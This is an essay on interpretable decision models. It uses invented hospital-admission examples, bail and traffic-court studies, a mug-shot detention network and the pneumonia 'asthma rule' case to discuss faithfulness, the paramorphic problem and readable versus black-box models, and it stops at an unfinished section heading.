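# Transparency by design in learned decision models: what counts as an explanation a domain expert can read

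## What an explanation of a decision has to do

A decision model is a function that takes what someone knows about a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a policy. A computer learns the model from records, such as the test results of thousands of past patients and notes of what the doctor did for each. Some decision models recommend or make new decisions about patients, prisoners or loan applicants. Others are behavioural descriptions, which researchers fit to past decisions to find out how people made them. A behavioural description can help people understand and check clinical practice, as Matsson (2025) argues in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, but only if it is both accurate and interpretable.

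Many decision models, such as large neural networks, are black boxes, meaning that nobody can follow their computation by reading it. One remedy is a post-hoc explanation, a separate account of a model that people cannot read. The other is transparency by design, where a domain expert can read the model that produces the decision. A domain expert is someone, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer, who makes or reviews such decisions for a living and does not need to know any machine learning.

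In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) write that a transparent description should "locate the factors that contribute to individual decisions", in language that domain experts readily understand. They describe how doctors diagnose dementia in terms of the doctors' changing beliefs about each patient.

This is hard to disagree with, but it is also hard to test unless we split it into separate requirements. An explanation has to apply to the particular case, such as this patient tonight, rather than to patients on average. It has to name the factors that mattered and give the direction of each one's effect. It has to let the reader predict what would have changed the decision. And it has to use the practitioner's own terms, such as blood pressure or a diagnosis. The original sentence does not mention what would have changed the decision, but this requirement helps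 define "contribute", because if a factor contributed to a decision, some change in that factor would ordinarily have altered it.

Hüyük and colleagues use their requirement to rule out two popular methods. A recurrent neural network reads a patient's history visit by visit and keeps a running summary as a list of numbers. It may predict the doctor's next action well, but the numbers don't correspond to anything a doctor has a word for. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes that would make the observed decisions the best. The reward function describes what the doctor seems to be aiming at in general, but the reader still has to work out why the doctor ordered a particular scan at a particular visit.

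### One admission, written three ways

In an invented case, a 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her oxygen saturation is 91%, a little low. She lives alone and can walk without help. Three decision models, all fitted to the same hospital's records, recommend admission.

The simplest explanation is a rule, such as "admit if oxygen saturation is below 92% and age is 65 or over; otherwise send home." When the rule admits a patient, a doctor can check in seconds that both conditions hold. Both were necessary, since the rule would have sent the patient home at a saturation of 93% or at age 64. Whether the patient lives alone made no difference, because the rule doesn't use it. The doctor can also see that the rule is flawed, because it would send home a man of 60 with a saturation of 80%.

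The next model is a points sum, with admission at 4 points or more:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation below 92% | +3 |
| Age 65 or over | +2 |
| Lives alone | +1 |
| Walks without help | −2 |

The patient scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 4, which is just enough for admission. The doctor can see from the sum how close the decision was and that one factor counted against admission. If the patient had a husband at home, she would have scored 3 and not been admitted. This explanation requires some arithmetic and the strong assumption that living alone is worth one point whatever else is true of the patient.

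The last model is a very small neural network. Write s for the percentage points by which saturation falls short of 96 (here 5), a for age in decades (7.2), and l and w for living alone and walking without help (both 1). The network computes two intermediate numbers and then a probability:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6s + 0.3a − 0.8w − 2.5) = 1.86

h₂ = max(0, 0.5a − 0.4s + 0.9l − 1.2) = 1.30

P(admit) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.4h₁ − 0.7h₂ − 0.5)) ≈ 0.77

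The doctor learns from the output that admission is likely, but to learn more has to change the inputs and see how the output changes. Setting l to 0 raises the probability to 0.86, so living alone counts *against* admission for this patient. If the same patient had a saturation of 86%, h₂ would be zero either way and living alone would make no difference. The doctor cannot tell from the formulas whether this is a sensible pattern or a quirk of the records, because h₂ does not correspond to anything in medicine. This network has only two intermediate numbers, whereas a working one may have millions.

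### Same decisions, different factors

So the three models give the same result for the patient but contradict one another about living alone. Even with many records, choosing the model that matches the most decisions does not always resolve this contradiction.

Suppose that in 500 records every confused patient came by ambulance, nobody else did, and the doctors admitted exactly those patients. "Admit the confused" and "admit whoever comes by ambulance" both match all 500 decisions, and so does every weighted mixture of the two. Let c be 1 if a patient is confused and 0 otherwise, and let m be the same for arriving by ambulance. Since c = m in every record, αc + (1 − α)m = c for any α, so the data don't determine α. But the doctors would be responding to a symptom under the first rule and to the means of arrival under the second, and the two rules would give different decisions for a confused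 patient who arrived without an ambulance.

Psychologists knew that a model can predict judgements without showing how people make them well before machine learning researchers took up the problem. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, fitted weighted sums to clinicians' judgements and warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. If X + Y predicts a judge's ratings, then so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which gives the same number for positive scores through a different calculation. Nobody can tell from the ratings which formula the judge is "using". Hoffman called such models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

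Hoffman tested whether judges can accurately describe how they make decisions. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much each had mattered. For one judge, the best weighted sum correlated 0.83 with the ratings, and the judge's stated weights agreed closely with the fitted ones. For the other, the correlation was 0.95, but the stated weights were further from the fitted ones. In a related experiment, a psychologist described an elaborate way of reading patterns in test scores. A model built to that description correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. These are single judges, and Hoffman is careful not to generalise from them, but they show that a practitioner's own account can't safely be used to check whether an explanation is correct.

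Fitted weights can mislead too. Suppose one cue correlates 0.4 with the judgements, another does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. Regression then gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.566, even if the judge never saw the second cue. Hoffman corrects this by multiplying each weight by that cue's own correlation with the judgements and dividing by R², the share of variance the model accounts for. The second cue then gets a weight of zero. This correction works for partly correlated cues, but not for confusion and the ambulance, which are perfectly correlated, because the formula for the original weights becomes zero divided by zero.

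A recent experiment shows the same thing in neural networks. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to copy one optimal driver in a simulated taxi game, varying only the random starting point. They then compared the networks using a program that works out every situation a driver can reach. Eighty-two behaved identically, but a standard measure of sensitivity to inputs ranked the inputs differently across networks. These differences were modest (fuel second and position third, or the reverse), and the measure may be unreliable. Stronger evidence came from changing the task for five networks that had always completed five jobs. When they had to complete seven, one still always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18%, and two never did.

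### Measuring fit and faithfulness

Action matching is how well a model predicts the actions in the records. The plainest version counts matches, but most models return probabilities, and there are better ways to score those. Here are five invented patients:

| Patient | Predicted probability of admission | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | admitted |
| B | 0.8 | admitted |
| C | 0.7 | sent home |
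| D | 0.4 | admitted |
| E | 0.2 | sent home |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the model matches three of the five decisions. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Three admitted patients and two sent home make six pairs, and the model orders five correctly but scores D below C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. Here it is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 5 ≈ 0.19. Halving every probability in the table would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order would not change, but would worsen the Brier score to about 0.29.

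Both descriptions of the ambulance records would score perfectly on all of these. Faithfulness, a separate property, is how well an explanation matches what determines the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights because they would learn when to trust the system, but the highlights would still be a false account of how it works. So an expert's approval or improved performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

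Faithfulness is hard to measure directly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they examine are sufficiency, which tests whether the output stays the same when only the named factors are kept, and comprehensiveness, which tests whether it changes when those factors are removed. Suppose a rule admits anyone who has low oxygen and is over 65, or who is confused and lives alone, and a patient has all four features. "Low oxygen and over 65" is sufficient, but removing it changes nothing, because the other half of the rule still applies. "Low oxygen and confused" is not sufficient, but removing it reverses the decision. Shanklin and colleagues think that the choice between them depends on what the explanation is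 for, and that seems right. A doctor asking whether the admission was justified wants the first pair, while someone asking what would have to change before the patient could go home wants the second.

### The case for readable models, and an objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that in medicine and criminal justice people should build readable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones. Even full agreement would not show that the explanation describes how the model works. For example, age and criminal history correlate with race in American arrest data, so "this person is predicted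 to be arrested because they are black" might match the output of a model that never uses race.

Rudin also finds it inadequate to explain a decision only by the smallest change that would have reversed it, such as $1,000 less debt on a loan application. The smallest change may differ from person to person, and the expert often knows things that are not in the database. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge. A judge could see that at once in a readable model and would know to allow for it.

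The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS with its 130-odd inputs. A computer can find such rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.01, each additional rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact solution is computationally hard in general, but it took under a minute for the Florida data. Matsson similarly reports that, for behavioural descriptions, readable models performed about as well as black boxes on four clinical tasks. Rudin's later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), limits the claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different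 outcomes, and leaves images and language to large neural networks.

Before Rudin's paper, Lipton (2016) had objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word "interpretable" covers several different properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own. It has algorithmic transparency if we understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution. The small admissions network is simulatable by hand but not decomposable. Each rule in a list of 2,000 would have its own meaning, but the list would be too long for a person to work through in reasonable time. Even a clearly labelled weight may not have an obvious meaning. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative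 depending on whether the model also includes old age. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also calls interpretability ill-defined, and sorts its models by Lipton's three properties.

I take the objection to be correct, and less damaging to Rudin than it may look.

Rudin concedes that there is no all-purpose definition of interpretability and asks only that a model's form suit its readers, which is easy to check for a list of three rules. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be tested. Researchers had made this claim about attention weights, the numbers some language models use to weigh parts of a text, until later experiments cast doubt on it. However, a short rule list is the model's entire computation, unlike attention weights, which are only one part of a larger one.

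The more serious limit concerns behavioural descriptions. Rudin explains the success of simple models by the large number of models that fit noisy data about equally well, some of which are likely to be simple. This is an advantage when the model makes the decisions, because whichever simple model a court or hospital adopts becomes the actual basis of its decisions. But it is a problem for a model of how doctors already decide. The rule list shows exactly how it reaches its own outputs, but there may be a dozen others, just as short and accurate, that name different factors, so its accuracy doesn't establish which factors the doctors use.

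## Detention before trial: a one-reason rule, a weighted sum and a network that reads faces

After an arrest, a court decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in custody. The hearing often takes only minutes, though the wait can last for months. Researchers have used a short rule, a weighted sum and a neural network to describe how courts make this decision. Since these models describe behaviour, the test for each is whether it identifies the factors that courts actually respond to.

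### Two ways of combining reasons

In England this decision usually falls to magistrates, most of whom are not lawyers and who often sit together as a bench. They can release a defendant on bail, with or without conditions, or remand the defendant in custody. People often expect such decisions to take account of all the relevant information. Franklin's rule is a model that does so, and its name comes from Benjamin Franklin, who recommended listing the pros and cons of a decision and weighing them against each other. Call each piece of information a cue, and let x be 1 if the cue points towards detention and 0 otherwise. Franklin's rule is then

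detain if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ threshold,

where each w is the weight of a cue.

The matching heuristic uses fewer cues and no addition. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) describes how to build it. From past cases, the researcher finds each cue's critical value, the one that goes with harsh decisions, such as "the prosecution opposes bail". The researcher then ranks the cues by how often the court was harsh when the critical value was present. The rule for a new defendant is to check up to k cues in that order and detain at the first critical value, or grant bail if there is none. The researcher chooses the k that gives the most correct predictions on the past cases.

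In an invented court, the cues are whether the prosecution opposes bail (weight 0.5), whether the previous court detained the defendant (0.3) and whether the police did (0.2). The threshold is 0.4, and the heuristic checks the first two cues.

| Cues that point to detention | Sum | Franklin's rule | Matching heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution only | 0.5 | detain | detain |
| Previous court only | 0.3 | bail | detain |
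| Police only | 0.2 | bail | bail |
| Prosecution and previous court | 0.8 | detain | detain |
| Previous court and police | 0.5 | detain | detain |

The models give different decisions for a defendant whom only the previous court detained. The weighted sum is 0.3, which is below the threshold, so that model grants bail. The heuristic denies bail because it needs just one critical value. (If k were 1, the heuristic would never reach that cue and would grant bail too.) The models give the same decisions for the three combinations that the table leaves out, so they differ on one of eight. A researcher therefore needs many defendants of exactly that kind to tell the models apart.

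Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would remove even this disagreement. A weighted sum can always reproduce the matching heuristic's decisions if each of the k cues has a weight of 1, the rest have a weight of 0, and the threshold is 1. Once the k cues are fixed, the order of the search doesn't affect the outcome. Records of decisions can therefore show that one reason is enough for detention, but not that magistrates stop looking once they have found it, which is Hoffman's paramorphic problem again.

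The choice between the models still matters to someone who wants to change a decision. Suppose the prosecution opposes a defendant's release and the previous court also detained the defendant. Under the heuristic, the prosecution's objection is the reason for detention because the search ends there. If the prosecution withdrew its objection, the search would move on to the previous court's decision and the defendant would still be detained. Under Franklin's rule, the sum would drop from 0.8 to 0.3 and the defendant would be released. A defence lawyer who read "detained because the prosecution objected" would therefore know the heuristic's reason, but could wrongly infer that withdrawing the objection would lead to release.

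### What the London benches followed

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested both models on bail decisions in two London courts. In both courts, the matching heuristic predicted them better than the more complex model, which represented the principles of due process. The benches relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, which Dhami called "passing the buck".

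This explanation is about as readable as it could be. A magistrate would understand it at once and would probably object to it.

Dhami found that the earlier decisions by the police and prosecution were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases. This weakens the argument that following those decisions is a sensible shortcut for the bench because they already reflect the facts of the case. However, the finding covers only the recorded characteristics. An unrecorded fact, such as a threat to a witness, might have influenced both the prosecution and the bench. The rule would then predict the bench's decisions well but misidentify the reason for them.

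Dhami's doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), helps somewhat with this because it studied individual magistrates judging hypothetical cases as well as benches deciding real ones. In a hypothetical case the magistrate knows only what the researcher has written down, so there is no hidden threat to a witness. The matching heuristic, in which the magistrates based their decisions on a single cue, again did better than two weighted models. The cues that came up in court also had few correlations with one another, which makes them easier to separate than confusion and arrival by ambulance in the invented hospital records.

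The magistrates' own accounts did not fit the models well. In the models, some magistrates relied on cues that the law on bail mentions, while others relied on cues related to the defendant or to crime control. The magistrates did not report these "extra-legal" cues as influential. They were highly confident in their decisions, although most were inconsistent to some degree. The mismatch between the magistrates' reports and the fitted rules doesn't show which is wrong, because both are indirect evidence of how the magistrates decided. The hypothetical cases make it more plausible that the models are right and the magistrates are wrong about themselves.

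Often there is no official account of a decision to compare with a model. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, observed 742 hearings in magistrates' courts across England. Its report, *Remand Decision Making in the Magistrates Court* (2023), found that decision makers rarely gave reasons, although the law requires them to. A fitted rule may be the only explanation for many of these decisions, which makes it more useful but also harder to check.

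### Traffic judges and a tie

Leiser and Schatzberg tried to reproduce the heuristic's advantage with 639 closed files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They coded eleven cues, including the seriousness of the offence, previous offences, whether a lawyer appeared and whether the defendant turned up. They fitted each model to a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times.

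The best versions of the two models each matched about 60% of the decisions in the test halves, where guessing would match 50%. The weighted sum was slightly but not significantly more accurate. The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum used between six and nine, so the heuristic is more readable if brevity is what makes a model readable. But a reader of either model would be wrong about four decisions in ten, so we can't learn much from either about why a particular driver lost their licence.

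The method may explain why the results differed from those in London. The psychologist Arndt Bröder had objected that the earlier comparison by Dhami and Peter Ayton was unfair, because the heuristic could choose how many cues to use while the weighted sum had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg gave the weighted sum the same freedom, and its fit did not improve.

They also changed how the heuristic picks its critical values. Suppose a court punishes 300 of 400 men severely and 90 of 100 women. Dhami's 2003 version compares counts, so it makes "male" the critical value. Comparing rates makes "female" the critical value instead, because the court punishes 90% of women severely and 75% of men. Comparing rates raised the heuristic's fit from 0.57 to 0.61, so Dhami's method, if anything, understated its fit. At least in the traffic data, neither correction suggests that the London result came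 from a bias in the heuristic's favour.

The cues seem a more likely explanation. The London benches followed the police, the prosecution and the previous court, whereas none of the eleven traffic cues was anyone else's decision or recommendation. A one-reason rule should do better when one of the reasons is someone's overall judgment of the case than when the reasons are separate facts, such as a driver's age and type of vehicle.

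The outcomes also differed, since a traffic judge could combine a fine, a suspended licence and a prison term, and sometimes traded one for another. Leiser and Schatzberg asked four traffic lawyers to rate the severity of 54 combinations, but the lawyers disagreed so much that the researchers gave the three parts equal weight. They then called the harsher half of all sentences "punitive". This makeshift scale may explain some of the poor fit, since a judge who followed a simple rule perfectly would look erratic if the researchers measured severity differently.

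The two judges also differed from each other. Judge A punished 89% of absent Arab defendants severely, against 46% of Arab defendants who appeared and 49% of absent Jewish defendants. This pattern rests on fewer than 30 people. A weighted sum that scores ethnicity and absence separately can't capture it, so the researchers added the combination as a separate cue. Judge B's decisions showed no such pattern, and the cues that best predicted one judge's severity had almost no correlation with those that best predicted the other's. Both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

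### A separate tree for each magistrate

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), by Manchanda, Chen and colleagues including Rudin, mainly examines how judges differ in their bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. This much larger study covers 22,361 cases before 21 magistrates. In each case the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or set a cash amount. They refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases.

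For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues collected every small decision tree that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as "is the defendant under 25?", that leads to an answer. One magistrate had 1,188 trees that fitted this well and another had 40. Because no single tree was the only good description, the researchers averaged the importance of each factor over the good trees. Age, previous warrants and certain types of crime mattered for magistrates generally, but the other important factors varied between magistrates.

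Trees with no more than five levels of questions matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But a rule that refused everyone would match 82.5% of the decisions in the whole dataset. The figures for the trees also exclude cases that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. With those cases included, the accuracy of the best tree ranged from 60% to 99%.

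The researchers checked the hearing records and arrest forms for a sample of the cases they had excluded. Every one involved a clerical error, a charge in another county or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the data lacked. It is reasonable to exclude clerical errors, but cases with missing details are harder to leave out of an account of how magistrates decide, because the magistrate in those cases had a reason specific to that defendant.

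When deciding similar cases, the magistrates agreed with themselves 76% of the time but with a colleague only about 55% of the time. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger. If London benches varied this much, a single rule for a whole court might describe none of them accurately.

### The face as a factor

These models can use only recorded factors, and the data in these studies did not include what the defendants looked like. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) matched mug shots from the sheriff of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, with judges' decisions in 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020. In their main data, the judges detained about 23% of defendants.

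They trained one model on the charge, criminal record, age and gender, and a neural network on nothing but the pixels of the mug shot. Together the two models reached an AUROC of 0.780. The network alone reached 0.625. Since 0.5 is chance, the face accounts for

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictive signal. R², the share of variation explained, was 0.03 for the face and 0.11 for everything together, which puts the face's share at 27%.

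Faces account for up to half of the *predictable* variation but about 3% of the total, because most of the variation was not predictable from either source. A mug shot also reveals gender and age, which were already in the other model, so these shares don't measure what the photograph adds to that model. Still, judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, a large difference compared with the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

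Gender alone explains about 20% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then added age, race, skin tone, four traits that psychologists already knew to affect how people react to faces, and the guesses of people paid to predict the judges' decisions. This raised the figure only to 22%. The network's predictions remained almost as strongly related to the judges' decisions after the researchers controlled for all of these factors, so the unexplained variation was more than noise and reflected something in the photographs that nobody had yet named.

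### Turning the network's predictions into words

A common post-hoc explanation for image models is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not show the direction of an effect, such as whether a wider jaw makes detention more or less likely.

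They used pairs of artificial faces instead. Changing the pixels of a photograph directly to raise the predicted risk of detention soon produces something that no longer looks like a face. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another classifies them as real or artificial, until the artificial ones looked real. By using only faces that this system could produce, they could raise or lower the predicted risk and keep the picture realistic. In one pair, the predicted risk was 13% for one face and 41% for the other, and the two otherwise looked much alike.

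Ludwig and Mullainathan asked strangers to name what the pairs showed, because they worried that they might read their own ideas into the faces, as people do with ink blots. They also wanted a procedure that other people could repeat with the same result. Other work has relied more on researchers' own inspection. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict how people play simple games, then focused on the games where it was right and the leading economic model was wrong.

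The researchers first tested this with age, a trait everyone knows. After seeing pairs of faces that differed in predicted age, people picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people looked at 50 pairs that differed in predicted detention. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs with feedback they chose the face with the higher predicted chance of detention 67% of the time. When asked what differed, nearly 40% described grooming, using words such as "cleaner" or "scruffy".

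A shared impression could still be mistaken, so 343 other people rated the real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants rated as better groomed had lower predicted risk, as they should if the name was right. But the ratings were noisy, and two people's ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14. The researchers averaged about eleven ratings for each test photograph, which gives a score with a reliability of roughly 0.64 by the standard formula. Anyone can understand "well-groomed", but people don't apply it consistently, so readers will disagree about which faces fit an explanation that uses it.

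To find another factor, the researchers matched each detained defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and similar skin tone, then trained a new network on these pairs so that grooming could no longer help it predict detention. People described the artificial faces from this round with words like "wider" and "rounded", and about 22% of the comments described a heavy or full face. Raters again scored the real photographs, and defendants with heavier faces had lower predicted risk.

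### How much the two names explain

Both traits also predict what the judges did, and in the same direction: judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the network's predictions, on its own | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Fall in the detention rate for a one-standard-deviation rise in the trait | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
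| Gap in detention between the top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

Both gaps between quarters are larger than the 4.8 points between violent and non-violent arrests. The findings held in another 19,009 cases that the researchers did not look at until the journal had accepted the article.

Together, though, the two named traits explain only 6% of the variation in the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that these traits and all the known factors explain 27%, which leaves nearly three quarters unexplained. Gender accounts for most of the 27%, and the new traits add only five points to what the known factors explain. The researchers could repeat the procedure to find more traits, but it isn't clear how many rounds would work, since each one requires matching defendants on more characteristics.

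The result is faithful in a limited sense, because independent ratings show that the named traits correlate with the network's output. Most post-hoc explanations lack such evidence. But the traits would not tell a defendant why the network gave a high prediction for one particular photograph. A pair of artificial faces made from that photograph might be more useful than the words, because it would show which changes to the face would change the prediction.

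The names also explain little about the judges' decisions. Grooming and heaviness together account for 0.6% of the variation, which is enough to matter across thousands of cases but far too little to explain any one of them.

### What practitioners recognised, and what causes what

Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 people from a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base detention decisions on. The respondents mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance except race. After seeing pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

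These practitioners were good at guessing which defendant in a pair the judge had detained. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in the decisions, and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together they explained 3.4%, almost exactly the sum, so the guesses and the predictions reflected largely different information. The sample was small and included no judges, but the result suggests that asking experts whether an explanation looks right would have been a poor test here, since they might well have rejected two factors that predict decisions.

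Appearance may be related to judges' decisions without changing them, because grooming might stand for something else, such as drug use, mental illness or poverty. The researchers had people rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and poverty, and used drug arrests as an indicator of drug use. The relationship remained after they controlled for these. But judges also hear the police report and what people say in court, and neither was in the data.

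Another possibility is that judges use the face as a clue to risk, which American law requires them to assess. If this explained their decisions, rearrest would rise by 1.14 for each unit of the network's prediction. Among released defendants it rose by 0.61. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, but to bring the overall figure to 1.14, the link between face and rearrest would have to be nearly five times as strong among them as among those released. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the network has detected errors by judges. They add that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because the police may also react to faces.

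The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which people played the role of a judge. The researchers randomly assigned charges and criminal records to artificial faces, and made some of the faces better groomed or heavier. With the charge and record held constant, people were more likely to detain defendants who were less groomed or less heavy-faced. These effects were as large as those of raising a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively. Because the faces were chosen at random, a hidden link with drug use or poverty can't explain the result, although altering one trait may also have altered another aspect of the face. The participants were not judges and nobody went to jail, so settling the matter would take an experiment in real courts, such as one that changed defendants' grooming before their hearings.

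## Pneumonia admissions: how readable models exposed a dangerous pattern

The bail models described decisions that courts had already made. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built models to advise doctors on new pneumonia patients, and a misleading pattern in these models could kill someone. The researchers planned to predict each patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and send the others home with antibiotics.

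In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. Each record covered 46 factors, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a set of learned rules and logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability.

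The researchers used each model to select the 10% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, then repeated this in steps of 10% up to 60%, and counted how many of the selected patients had died. At every level, the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The models differed much more in size. One used nine factors and ten fitted numbers, while the neural network had about 600 weights and the rule sets averaged 204 rules.

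A more dramatic comparison, in which the network scored an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, comes from a different set of records. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, studied 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", which included severe complications and some emergencies needing intensive care as well as death. These are the scores on 686 test patients:

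| Model | Trained on 800 patients | Trained on 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Learned rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression performed worse with twice as much data, possibly because of how the researchers selected its factors. Much of the 0.09 gap therefore seems to come from one poorly fitted regression. The rules scored 0.012 below the network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

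### The asthma rule

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the project's rule learner, which searched the records for rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. If no rule applied, it predicted high risk.

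A second program chose which rules to keep, based on the penalty set for each kind of mistake. When the penalties were equal, the chosen rules labelled 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, and 422 of those patients died. This model was correct for about 90% of patients but useless for deciding whom to send home. When the penalty for a missed death was 30 times that for a false alarm, the rules labelled 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died. That 1% death rate met the doctors' standard, although the model was correct for only about 45% of patients.

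On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors could see at once that something was wrong. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

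Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 25% of the asthma patients who are treated for it at home and 6% of those treated in intensive care, and that hospitals send all of them to intensive care. The records will show a death rate of 6%, against 11% for everyone else. A model that predicts 6% is correct about patients who get the usual treatment. But if a doctor uses the prediction to decide who can go home, these patients will lose the treatment that made their risk low.

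In 1997, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails here. They couldn't test it on their records because every patient had been in hospital. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could have tested it, but they considered such a trial unethical.

The project relied on the same assumption to estimate how much money a better model would save. In the 2005 study, the network recommended admitting 43% of the test patients, whereas doctors had admitted 59%. Cooper and colleagues calculated that following the network's advice in American emergency departments would save about $1.5 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the 132 patients who had been in hospital but whom the network would have sent home would have done just as well without hospital care.

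The well-known explanation of the asthma rule has limited evidence behind it. The rule does not appear in the 1995 and 1997 papers, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures on how hospitals treated asthma patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A patient sent home would lose the benefit of intensive care but might keep the benefit of having caught the infection early. The rule combines the two effects, so a doctor cannot tell from it how dangerous home treatment would be.

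### Why the network never reached patients

The researchers reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the network had surely learned it too. They could have fixed that problem by, for example, retraining the network without asthma patients. They worried more that the network might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

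The researchers therefore decided to use only models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct that mistake by changing one weight.

I think this was the right decision, especially since the network was only slightly more accurate. But the rules had not exposed every problem. Two decades later, a more detailed readable model linked chest pain and heart disease to lower risk as well, probably because these patients also got faster or more intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference talk about the case, reports that the rule learner had produced no rules about either. A hospital that checked a network by reading a rule list would therefore have missed both patterns, because reading one model does not reveal everything another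 has learned from the same records.

### A sum of curves

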